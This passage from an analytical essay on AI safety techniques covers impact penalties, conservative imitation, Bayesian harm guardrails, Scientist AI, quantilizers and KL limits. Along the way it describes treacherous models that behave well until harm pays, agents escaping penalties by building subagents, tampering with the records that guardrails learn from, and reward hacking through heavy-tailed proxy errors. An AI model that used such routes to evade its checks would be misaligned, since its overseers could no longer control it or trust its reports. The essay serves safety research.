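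The revision also gives up part of what the original offered because, as one critic pointed out, a penalty on the agent's ability to achieve its own goal can't prevent side effects even in principle. Breaking a vase doesn't make an agent better at producing paperclips, so the new penalty doesn't apply. The critic also thought that the agent would probably either do nothing or simply maximise its reward, depending on λ, and objected that the off-switch test was far from enough evidence.

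### Tests in larger environments

In 2019, Turner and his colleagues tested the original penalty in five small gridworlds where an agent might wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt or interfere with a moving pallet. The version with rollouts avoided all five mistakes, and a version without them failed only on the off-switch. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate test.

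*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test, based on the Game of Life, in which patterns of living cells grow and change by fixed rules. It concluded that impact penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, with a single auxiliary goal that a neural network had learned from random exploration. It measured side effects as damage to green cells, which the task reward ignored.

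| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent without the penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Create patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These are substantial reductions in worlds with billions of possible states, but the last task shows that the penalty can fail to prevent most of the damage. Making the penalty much stronger caused the agent to stop moving.

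In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the idea to language-model agents, replacing the agent's future abilities with scores from a panel of weaker models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. Their method raises λ after each harmful action and lowers it after each harmless one, to keep the average rate of harm near a chosen target.

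In 100-step runs of a text adventure, an unconstrained agent had an ethical violation rate of 21.5 per cent. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the agent earned about as much reward as before. A 5 per cent target lowered the rate to 6.2 per cent, but reward fell from 54.0 to 39.5. On 300 programming problems with an agent sometimes instructed to misbehave, a 5 per cent target cut the share of harmful solutions from 55 to 5 per cent, but also cut the share of problems solved from 29.0 to 14.3 per cent. Always using the cautious baseline would have solved 12.0 per cent.

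Overman and Bayati prove a bound on harm that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. If λ starts at zero, the average harm over n steps is at most

target + (L/η + 1)/n,

where L is a value of λ high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline, and η controls how fast λ changes. With L at 1, η at 0.1 and a target of 5 per cent, the bound after 100 steps is 16 per cent. It approaches the target as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that someone observes the harm after each step, or at least within a fixed delay.

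None of these experiments tests whether an agent can escape its penalty by building another agent. The panel in Overman and Bayati's method could in principle catch Armstrong's trick, because its members can score the building of a subagent directly. But they would have to recognise what the agent was building, and a bound on average harm gives little protection if they don't. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method suits frequent harms better than extremely rare catastrophes. If an agent released an unconstrained subagent at step 500 and did no other harm, its recorded rate of harm over 1,000 steps would be at most 0.1 per cent.

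## A veto held by every plausible model of the world

Overman and Bayati's agent becomes more cautious after each harmful action, which is too late if the first one is a catastrophe. A veto-holder has to predict the first harm to prevent it. The E in the veto inequality represents such predictions, which so far have come from a single set of beliefs that may underestimate a danger. One remedy is to keep many hypotheses about the world and let any that fits the evidence well enough block an action.

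### Weighing hypotheses by the evidence

A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior, which is a weight for how plausible the hypothesis is before any evidence arrives. After each observation, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 to get the posterior.

Suppose an agent watches a human demonstrator choose between actions a and b. The agent has three models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior of one third.

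| Model | Chance of a | Chance of b | Posterior after seeing b | Posterior after seeing b, then a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.510 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.286 | 0.490 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.476 | 0 |

Seeing *b* makes model 3 more likely, because model 3 gave *b* a probability of 1. Seeing *a* afterwards eliminates model 3, because *a* was impossible under it.

The agent could imitate the demonstrator by taking a weighted average of the models. After the first b, it would do b 77 per cent of the time. But a model with a large weight strongly influences the average, even if it is about to be wrong on the one occasion that matters.

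### Acting on the lowest estimate

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a more cautious rule. The agent gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. These lowest values usually sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to choose. If all three models in the table are plausible, the lowest values are 0 for a and 0.5 for b, so the agent does b with probability 0.5 and otherwise asks.

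The rule is meant for a world that never resets. An agent there can't learn from crashes the way a driver could if every wrecked car were replaced. According to Cohen and colleagues, all earlier proofs about imitation assumed some form of reset.

The rule also protects against malign models, which can make the agent ask the demonstrator but can't make it act. A learned model might contain an optimiser with its own goal, often called a mesa-optimiser, that predicts the demonstrator accurately until a false prediction would serve that goal. Cohen explains in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), the post that announced the paper, that the design limits what such an optimiser could accomplish. Suppose model 3 suddenly gives a probability of 1 to a third, disastrous action c. The other models give c a probability of 0, so the agent won't take it on its own. Model 3 also gives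 a and b a probability of 0, so the agent is certain to ask, and the demonstrator's answer eliminates model 3.

The veto can still change how often the agent does ordinary things. In the first example, if model 1 is true, the demonstrator does b half the time. The agent does b half the time without asking. The other half of the time it asks the demonstrator, who chooses b in half of those cases, so b happens three quarters of the time.

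As long as the true model counts as plausible, the agent is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action without asking, and asking can add at most the demonstrator's own probability of that action. No action can therefore be more than twice as likely at any one step as it would be under the demonstrator. Over ten steps, an event can become at most 1,024 times as likely, so a one-in-a-million event stays at about one in a thousand or less. Over 1,000 steps, the factor could reach 2^1000, which makes the limit useless. But if the agent's chance of asking never exceeds 1 per cent, the factor over 100 steps is at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7. The protection therefore lasts only if questions become rare.

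### How many models to take seriously

A number α determines which models count as plausible. The agent ranks its models from highest to lowest posterior and admits a model if its posterior is at least α times the total posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. With posteriors of 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, an α of 0.05 admits the first two models and an α of 0.005 admits all four.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model remains plausible forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w, where w is the true model's prior. If w is 0.01 and α is 0.0001, that probability is at least 99 per cent.

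A high α is dangerous because it can exclude the true model. Suppose a million models have equal weights and α is one in a thousand. Only a thousand models then count as plausible, and the true one probably isn't among them. If all thousand were malign and gave the same disastrous action a probability of 1, the agent would take it without asking. An α of one in a million would admit every model and prevent this. But designers don't know w, and Cohen and colleagues can't offer general guidance on estimating it.

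A low α has a cost too, because more models means more disagreement and more questions. Let θₜ be the chance that the agent asks at step t, and let N be the number of possible actions. The theorem on questions is that the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is at most

S = N(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this sum is finite, the chance of asking must shrink towards zero, though the agent may never stop asking completely.

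Cohen and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients. For each restaurant recommendation, the demonstrator chooses four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of one third, two thirds or one, which makes 531,441 possible demonstrators. Clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. At one point, the best-supported model gave a particular recommendation a probability of 22 per cent, and the lowest probability from any plausible model was 11 per cent. The agent therefore made that recommendation without asking the demonstrator 11 per cent of the time.

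In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked an average of 487 questions per run. Clients want a recommendation at three steps in eight, so the agent asked questions on roughly 4 per cent of their requests, and no client ever left. The theorem guarantees far less. With the test's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal priors, S is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better bound is possible.

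### Events the demonstrator would hardly ever cause

The theorem on unlikely events concerns any event that has probability p over t steps when the demonstrator makes every choice. It assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. With the agent in charge, the chance that the event happens while the true model stays plausible is at most

t²S / [ln(t²S/27p) − 3 ln ln(1 + (t²S/p)^(1/3)/3)]³.

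This bound falls to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, a w of 0.01, an α of 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, it drops below 1 only if p has several million zeros after the decimal point, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a one-in-a-billion accident. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, meaning p is exactly zero, the event stays impossible.

Even so, the theorem covers more than a veto based on a list of harms would. If the demonstrator would never poison a river, the agent won't either, even if nobody thought to mention rivers. But the theorem protects only against side effects that are unusual for the demonstrator, because the agent also learns the demonstrator's bad habits. If the demonstrator pours solvent down the drain every Friday, the plausible models will come to predict it, and the agent will do it without asking.

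It also requires the true model to be on the agent's list. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many settings, since no computer model of a person is exactly right. They think a good enough approximation would plausibly also keep bad events unlikely, but they haven't proved it. An imitator also can't do much better than the person it imitates. Designers who want better performance have to let the agent optimise, which raises the separate problem of how far it can safely depart from the demonstrator.

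### Malign models that misbehave on different days

In the comments on Cohen's post, Paul Christiano objected that malign models might force the agent to ask far too many questions. Suppose there are 1,000 of them, and each imitates the demonstrator perfectly except on one day, which is different for each model. On each of those days, one model disagrees with the rest and the agent has to ask. The answer eliminates only that model, so eliminating all of them takes 1,000 questions. The paper describes a similar worst case, in which the true model's weight rises only slightly at each step.

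Cohen hopes that wrong models will usually fail together. If half of the remaining models are wrong on the same day, one question eliminates them all, and about ten such questions narrow 1,000 models down to one. The paper suggests starting with a long run of questions, so that the true model has a large weight before the agent acts without asking.

Christiano replied that a competent malign model would make mistakes with a probability below one divided by the feasible length of training, so a long run of questions would eliminate the incompetent models and leave the dangerous ones. Cohen wasn't convinced that the fast phase would ever end, and he thought a malign model could misbehave early for reasons other than incompetence. Christiano answered that the phase must end if any treacherous models exist. They agreed that a theorem would need a formal version of Cohen's claim, but Cohen worried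 that this might just mean restating the claim in symbols and calling it an assumption.

Christiano's objection seems the stronger one, because the number of possible malign models could be enormous. One natural prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. If designers lower α in proportion to w, each extra bit in the true model multiplies the bound on questions by about 16. A hundred extra bits multiply it by about 10¹²⁰, and a program that predicts a person's choices would surely be much longer than 100 bits. The agent might ask far fewer questions than the bound allows, as it did in the travel agency test, but that test included no models that behave well until they have a chance to do harm. An agent that asks about everything is only as dangerous as its demonstrator, so the objection also concerns the agent's usefulness more than its safety.

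### A guardrail that uses the most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), the hypotheses are theories of the world instead of models of a demonstrator. The agent can have any goal. It proposes actions, and a guardrail rejects those whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. Harm is an event, H, and each theory assigns it a probability for each possible action.

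Suppose the threshold is 10 per cent and three theories disagree about an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is 6.5 per cent, the sum of the last column. A guardrail that used this average would allow the action, even though the action causes harm half the time if theory 3 is true.

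The simpler of the two proposed rules takes its estimate of harm from the theory with the highest value in the last column. Here that is theory 3, so the guardrail estimates a 50 per cent chance of harm and rejects the action. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true chance of harm is never above this estimate after enough observations, provided the observations are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like repeated rolls of the same die. With such data, the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior. Any theory that then has a higher value in the last column must give harm a higher probability than the true theory does.

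The proof doesn't give the number of observations needed, and the rule can fail badly before that number is reached. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.1 and gives harm a 50 per cent chance, while a false theory has a posterior of 0.9 and gives it 6 per cent. Multiplying each posterior by the chance of harm gives 0.05 for the true theory and 0.054 for the false one, so the guardrail uses the false theory and allows the action.

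An agent's observations are rarely i.i.d., because its actions affect what it sees next. When they aren't, the true theory may never get the highest posterior, but it is unlikely to lose nearly all of its weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If the prior is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the posterior has at least a 95 per cent chance of never falling below 0.0005.

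Bengio and colleagues explain this by imagining a share whose price is always 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Its expected price never rises, so nobody can expect to profit by holding it. If the price starts at 100, its chance of ever reaching 2,000 is at most 5 per cent, because otherwise someone could make money on average by buying the share and selling at 2,000.

The resulting guardrail can't leave out the true theory for long. It uses the same α rule as the imitator to decide which theories are plausible, and it rejects an action if the chance of harm is above the threshold under any of them. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from a plausible theory.

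When this bound holds, it covers every action at every time, so even a proposer that searches many plans can't find one whose chance of H the guardrail underestimates. This repairs E, and the repair doesn't weaken as the proposer improves. But such guarantees can easily become empty. A weaker version of the bound divides the highest value in the last column by δ times the prior. In the table, this gives an upper limit of 0.05/0.0005 = 100 on the probability of harm, which rules nothing out because no probability can exceed 1.

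As with imitation, the true theory has to be among the hypotheses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin repeatedly, but the only theories with any weight put the chance of heads at 75 per cent and 25 per cent. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior keeps switching forever between near-certainty about one theory and near-certainty about the other.

### A bandit that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the average reward. The agent prefers arms with high expected rewards and learns about the list from each result. But if a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The limit is set near the average reward expected from the best arm, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety, much as a company's pursuit of profit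 might.

Each episode lasted at most 25 steps and ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm. The results come from 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds.

| Guardrail's estimate of harm | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability, which no real guardrail would know | Near zero at low thresholds, many at 10 per cent | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
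| Highest among plausible theories, α near 1 | Frequent | Higher up to a point, then lower because of early deaths |
| Highest among plausible theories, middling α | Similar to the average | Similar to the average |
| Highest among plausible theories, α near 0 | Few | Low, because it rejects almost every action |
| Theory with the highest posterior × chance of harm | Few | Low |

Even perfect knowledge of the probabilities doesn't prevent deaths if the threshold is too high. If every action had a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, 93 per cent of full-length episodes (25 actions) would end in one. To keep the risk per episode below 1 per cent, the threshold would have to be about 0.04 per cent.

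No value of α gave a guardrail that was both safe and useful at every threshold. The 1,024 possible lists all have the same prior, so the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α. This is about 90 per cent when α is 0.0001, but above roughly 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee therefore applies only when α is small, near the values at which the guardrail rejects almost everything.

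In practice, when α was large, the estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, but this good overall record came from safer actions. For actions with a true 50 per cent chance of harm, Bengio and colleagues found that a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. Tests on typical actions could easily miss this.

### When the agent can change the record of harm

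A guardrail learns about harm from records, which an agent might tamper with. In one theory, H means that harm has happened, and in another it means that someone has recorded a harm. While the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the evidence cannot favour either. If the records then become false, the data will fit the second theory better, and the first theory, which is true, will lose weight.

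A guardrail that checks every plausible theory has an advantage here. If α is small enough, both theories are very likely to stay plausible until the records first fail. If the true theory also counts tampering as a harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the evidence would count against the true theory, so the protection depends on blocking the first attempt.

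The rest of the protection depends on what H includes. If H means injury to people, an action that kills every fish in a river will pass, even if every theory predicts that the fish will die. Bengio and colleagues don't require an exact definition of harm, and suggest that the theories could also include different interpretations of a safety rule written in ordinary language. If the rule forbids "serious damage" and one plausible interpretation includes fish, that interpretation can block the action. This extends the veto to side effects that nobody listed, provided they fall under some plausible interpretation of the rule. Each added interpretation can also make the guardrail block more useful work, and Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution among their open problems.

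They also don't know how to calculate the posterior efficiently for realistic theories. A neural network could estimate it, but the proofs don't apply to a network that makes errors, and the agent might learn to exploit those errors, as it could with any other veto-holder weaker than itself.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A further risk is that a network trained to estimate harm might itself be misaligned and report low risks to bring about some outcome. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI that is meant to limit this risk. Its predictor estimates the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, mathematics or code. The training data distinguish facts from claims, so "the Earth is flat" would enter only as a record that somebody said it. This should discourage the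 predictor from imitating people's opinions and goals.

The predictor is "disinterested" because its training never rewards it for what its answers cause. For example, it can learn to predict that publishing a price forecast will move the market, but training can't favour forecasts that move it in a particular direction. Any goals the whole system needs go into separate code that people can inspect.

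Bengio and colleagues express this idea mathematically using symmetry. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and published predictions affect which way it moves. A predictor with the hidden goal of keeping the marker at +5 could push it right from any point below 5 and left from any point above. If the line looks the same in a mirror, a disinterested predictor's predictions must also be the same in the mirror, so it can't do this. But it could still steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image, so the symmetry rules out only some hidden goals.

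When someone asks a question, the guardrail uses the predictor to compare two futures, one in which the system releases the answer and one in which it withholds it. It measures the difference in log-odds. If harm has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer when

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α,

where α is now a limit on added risk, not the test for plausible theories.

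When the risk is small, this rule depends mainly on the relative change in risk. With α at 0.5, the guardrail would withhold an answer that raised the risk of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, since that adds 0.69 to the log-odds. It would release an answer that raised the risk from 10 to 11 per cent, which adds only 0.11, even though that answer adds a hundred times as much probability of harm.

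The rule also removes the individual theories' veto, because the predictor's estimate is an average over the posterior. In the example with three theories, the estimate would be close to 6.5 per cent, and theory 3 could no longer reject the action alone. A theory that predicts harm raises the estimate only in proportion to its weight. The comparison treats withholding an answer as the safe default. Bengio and colleagues say that the threshold needs separate analysis where silence is dangerous, as it might be in a medical emergency.

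### Many small risks in one deployment

The limit α applies to one answer at a time. A second limit, A, covers the whole deployment and applies to the log-odds of harm under the guardrail relative to those under a system that never answers.

Staying below the first limit doesn't guarantee staying below the second. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe starts at one in a million and each of 1,000 answers adds 0.01 to its log-odds. With α at 0.05, the guardrail releases every answer. If the effects add up, the log-odds rise by 10 and the risk reaches about 2.2 per cent. Designers could divide a total budget A among the answers, allowing 0.001 each if A were 1. But they would have to know how the effects combine, and Bengio and colleagues leave this to whoever builds a particular system.

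The main theorem concerns the whole-deployment limit. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would add more than A to the log-odds of H. It then bounds the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor at any given step:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be sorted into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the posterior. R is the largest fraction of any band that is dangerous before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous fraction of any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

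The proof is short. No band starts with a dangerous fraction above R, and training can't multiply that fraction by more than C, so it is at most CR in every band and therefore overall. Almost all the interest is in the assumption that C is finite and the argument that C and R are both small.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because a difficult harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user. If one predictor in a hundred would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

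But the assumption matters a great deal, because a neural network that misunderstands what manipulation looks like could miss the danger in all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If one predictor in 10,000 had that misunderstanding, R would be at least one in 10,000 in some band. An appendix to the paper develops the argument geometrically, showing that if a predictor's errors were spread evenly in every direction across a trillion questions, hardly any of the total error would fall on the 10,000 that matter for this harm. But the appendix acknowledges that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss barely penalises.

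According to the paper, C should be small because training contains no signal that rewards harm. This is a sensible reason to expect that training won't search for dangerous predictors, but danger could still be accidentally linked to something that training does reward, such as a simple way of fitting the data.

Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Searching for dangerous predictors could show that R is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that R is small. A simpler result in the same paper doesn't require either number. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one that uses that posterior. This holds only if the exact posterior would keep the whole deployment below A, which designers must check or assume.

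### What Scientist AI leaves out

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, whereas the bounds from 2024 concern the true probability of harm. Suppose the training data contain nothing about a new chemical that always causes an explosion, and the posterior probability of an explosion is one in a million. A predictor that repeats this figure counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues exclude such honest mistakes, along with any other harm caused by too little data or computing power. They also exclude misuse of accurate answers, malicious queries, manipulated training data, deployments in which several predictors interact, and agents built on top of the predictor. They claim only a partial solution to the problem that a predictor might have knowledge it can't express in words.

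This leaves a narrower guarantee than the imitator's. The imitator's theorem applies to every event that the demonstrator would make unlikely, while Scientist AI's applies to one event, H, and only to the part of its risk that comes from misalignment in the predictor. It does not limit side effects outside H caused by the agent using the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues therefore leave designers the problem of choosing H. They think an imperfect choice is good enough for their theorem, which is about whether training produces a predictor that helps cause H. They also acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

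## How little free optimisation is needed to do harm

Designers can also limit how hard an agent searches, which may reduce harms that a guardrail's definition doesn't cover. These limits restrict how far the agent can depart from a base policy, which is a reference way of behaving, such as imitating humans. However, a departure large enough to cause a disaster can be tiny by some measures.

### Bits of selection

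One way to measure a search is by how unlikely its result would have been under the base policy. Selecting an outcome with base probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so each extra bit means the outcome was half as likely. An outcome with a 1 in 2 chance takes one bit, a 1 in 1,024 chance takes ten, and a 1 in a million chance takes about 20.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, an online post about getting useful work from an untrustworthy AI, attributes a similar measure to Yudkowsky. He compares the number of states at least as good as the one achieved with the total number of possible states. The post expresses doubt that the measure is completely correct, but treats it as at least an upper limit on how powerful the search was.

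Twenty bits of optimisation is not much, since 20 yes-or-no choices can supply it, as can a program that scores a million options and keeps the best. A limit of b bits means no outcome can become more than 2^b times as likely as under the base policy. A 10-bit limit would therefore allow a one-in-a-million accident to become a one-in-a-thousand accident.

### Sampling from the best few per cent

While at MIRI, Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, an agent with this kind of limit. It ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction q, weighting each action by its base probability. If the base policy is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans and q is 0.01, the agent picks one of the best ten at random.

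The guarantee follows from one fact about this rule. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Discarding everything outside the best fraction q and rescaling the rest multiplies each remaining probability by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action. If c(a) is a cost that is never negative, then

expected cost = sum of Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a)c(a).

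The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base policy. This bound holds even if nobody can measure the harm or knows which actions cause it. If the base policy's risk is one in a million per action and q is 0.01, which corresponds to 6.6 bits of selection, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 10,000 per action. The risk reaches this limit if all the harmful actions are among those the agent ranks highest.

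MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, adds that quantilization is the best strategy among those that guarantee equally low harm. Its example is an AI that could reduce cancer by increasing some other fatal illness. If the base policy would hardly ever do that, the quantilizer is unlikely to do it either, however well the plan scores. The quantilizer is also unlikely to build a maximiser if the base policy would hardly ever build one, whereas a satisficer is free to do so.

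But the bound weakens quickly with repetition. Over 10,000 actions, risks of one in 10,000 add up to a bound of 1, which is no limit because no probability can exceed 1. If each action independently carried the full risk, the chance of at least one accident would be 63 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent under the base policy.

Quantilizing each action separately gives less protection against harms that need several steps. Suppose a theft requires an agent to copy a password, open an account and move the money, and the base policy takes each step 1 per cent of the time. The base policy would then take all three with a probability of one in a million. An agent that quantilizes each action separately with q at 0.01 could take all three with certainty, if each ranks in the top 1 per cent of the base policy's actions at that point. An agent that quantilizes once, over whole plans, keeps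 the risk at one in 10,000 or less. But it has only 6.6 bits of optimisation for the whole job, which may not be enough to do much better than a person. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that a lot depends on the choice of base policy.

### What the demonstrations have to get right

The proof also requires that the omitted factor can only do harm. In *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, Carey (2019) works out what happens otherwise by dividing the agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit one, which they didn't. He assumes that the demonstrations lose at most k on the implicit reward on average. The quantilizer then loses at most k/q on the implicit reward if that reward is never above zero, but the possible loss grows by (1 − q)c/q if the reward can be as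 high as c.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the loss is at most 10 if the implicit reward is never positive. If the implicit reward can also add up to 5 points, the loss could be 55. Nine tenths of the demonstrations might each gain 5 while the tenth that scores best on the explicit reward loses 55, and the average would still be −1. The quantilizer may then copy only the harmful tenth. Carey proves that when the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee.

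He also tested quantilizers on three games with misleading rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line, but the explicit reward was for moving right, so an ordinary optimiser stayed on the hill to the right. In another, a one-legged robot leaned forward to earn its reward and fell over. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

The quantilizers had higher true scores than the optimiser in all three games, but their results against plain imitation were mixed. In the robot game, imitating the best 1 per cent of 3,835 recorded runs worked substantially better than imitating all of them, but quantilizers that imitated a larger share made little difference. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory offered a guarantee only in pinball. A trained network only approximates the distribution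 it should sample from, and its errors can cancel the small gain from a cautious quantilizer.

### Three ways to leave little optimisation free

A quantilizer limits the bits of optimisation in each choice. Designers could also let the agent optimise freely on rare occasions, or leave it only a few things to optimise. The risks are very different, even though all three sound like small amounts of optimisation.

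| What is small | Example | Effect on a one-in-a-million harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bits | The agent never uses more than 6.6 bits | At most one in 10,000 |
| Chance of acting freely | The agent follows the base policy 99% of the time and otherwise does whatever it likes | About 1% |
| Number of free variables | The agent controls one setting and can search all its values | Certain, if some value of the setting causes the harm |

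In the second row, the base risk hardly matters. If it were one in a trillion, the probability of harm would also rise to about 1 per cent, because an agent acting freely can cause the harm directly.

Counting variables is even less informative. By the theorem on omitted attributes, omitting just one attribute can allow an arbitrarily large loss. A dial with a million positions gives the agent about 20 bits of optimisation if the base policy sets it at random. A switch with two positions can give it as many if the base policy flips the switch only once in a million times. A small weight on a misaligned goal limits neither the search nor the outcomes the search may reach.

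### What a KL limit permits

The most widely used limit on optimisation is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a base policy β and an agent's policy π, it is

KL(π‖β) = sum over outcomes x of π(x) × ln(π(x)/β(x)).

KL divergence is the average, over what the agent actually does, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is than under a baseline policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Developers train language models to score well with a learned evaluator and often subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from an earlier version of the model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) reports that all the leading language models of the time used KL limits of this kind.

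The KL divergence averages the bits of selection an agent uses, weighted by how likely it is to use them, so an agent can select strongly on rare occasions and still keep the average low. Raising an event's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent contributes 0.01 × ln(10,000), or about 0.092 nats. The other outcomes become slightly less likely, which subtracts about 0.010. The total is only 0.082 nats, although the event has become 10,000 times more likely.

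The chi-squared divergence penalises the same change much more heavily. It is the sum of π(x)²/β(x), minus 1, which is about 100 for this change.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 99. An agent limited to either value is not necessarily about as safe as the quantilizer, though designers might think so. The highest risk each limit allows is as follows.

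| Limit | If the base risk is one in a million | If the base risk is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats | 38% | 25% |

If the harm becomes a thousand times rarer under the base policy, it also becomes a thousand times rarer under the quantilizer, but the probability of harm that the KL limit allows barely changes. An agent will use this freedom only if the harmful event scores well on its own goal, as it may for a misaligned agent.

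A KL limit does guarantee that the agent will never cause an outcome that the base policy would never cause, since giving that outcome any probability would make the divergence infinite. Some other limits don't guarantee this. One example is a limit on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could take a disastrous action 1 per cent of the time even if the base policy never took it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions such a limit makes more likely are those best for the agent's own goal.

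### When the proxy is sometimes wildly wrong

When a proxy equals true value plus an error, the frequency of enormous errors also determines how much an agent gains from small departures from its base policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* calls a distribution heavy-tailed, as returns on financial markets are, if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper proves that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

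The proof moves a little probability to very high scores. Suppose the chance of a score above x is 1/x³. Scores above 1,000 then have a probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1 per cent adds about 15 to the average score, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. The agent can get about the same gain with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats by raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000.

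This trick doesn't work if the tail is light. Suppose the chance of a score above x is e^(−x). Giving scores above 1,000 a probability of 1 per cent raises the average score by about 10 and requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. Raising the average by the same amount through scores above a million, which would need a probability of only 0.001 per cent, still requires about 10 nats.

True value may be light-tailed even when the proxy isn't. In that case, as the KL divergence approaches zero, average true value can't rise above its level under the base policy, so the agent's huge proxy score comes entirely from errors. People would end up worse off than under the base policy only if those errors came with real damage.

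If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty increases true value without limit. The same contrast between light and heavy tails applies, under slightly stronger conditions, to an agent that picks at random among outcomes with a proxy score above some threshold, which resembles a quantilizer. With heavy-tailed errors, raising the threshold eventually brings true value back to its original average. A quantilizer with a very small q could therefore take more risk than the base policy without increasing average true value.

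It also matters whether the proxy's errors are independent of true value. In one of the paper's examples, true value follows a bell curve, and the proxy is exactly right except for mediocre outputs, where its errors are large. The errors average zero at every level of true value, and all the tails are light. But the highest scores go to mediocre outputs that the proxy overrates, so extreme optimisation again achieves nothing.

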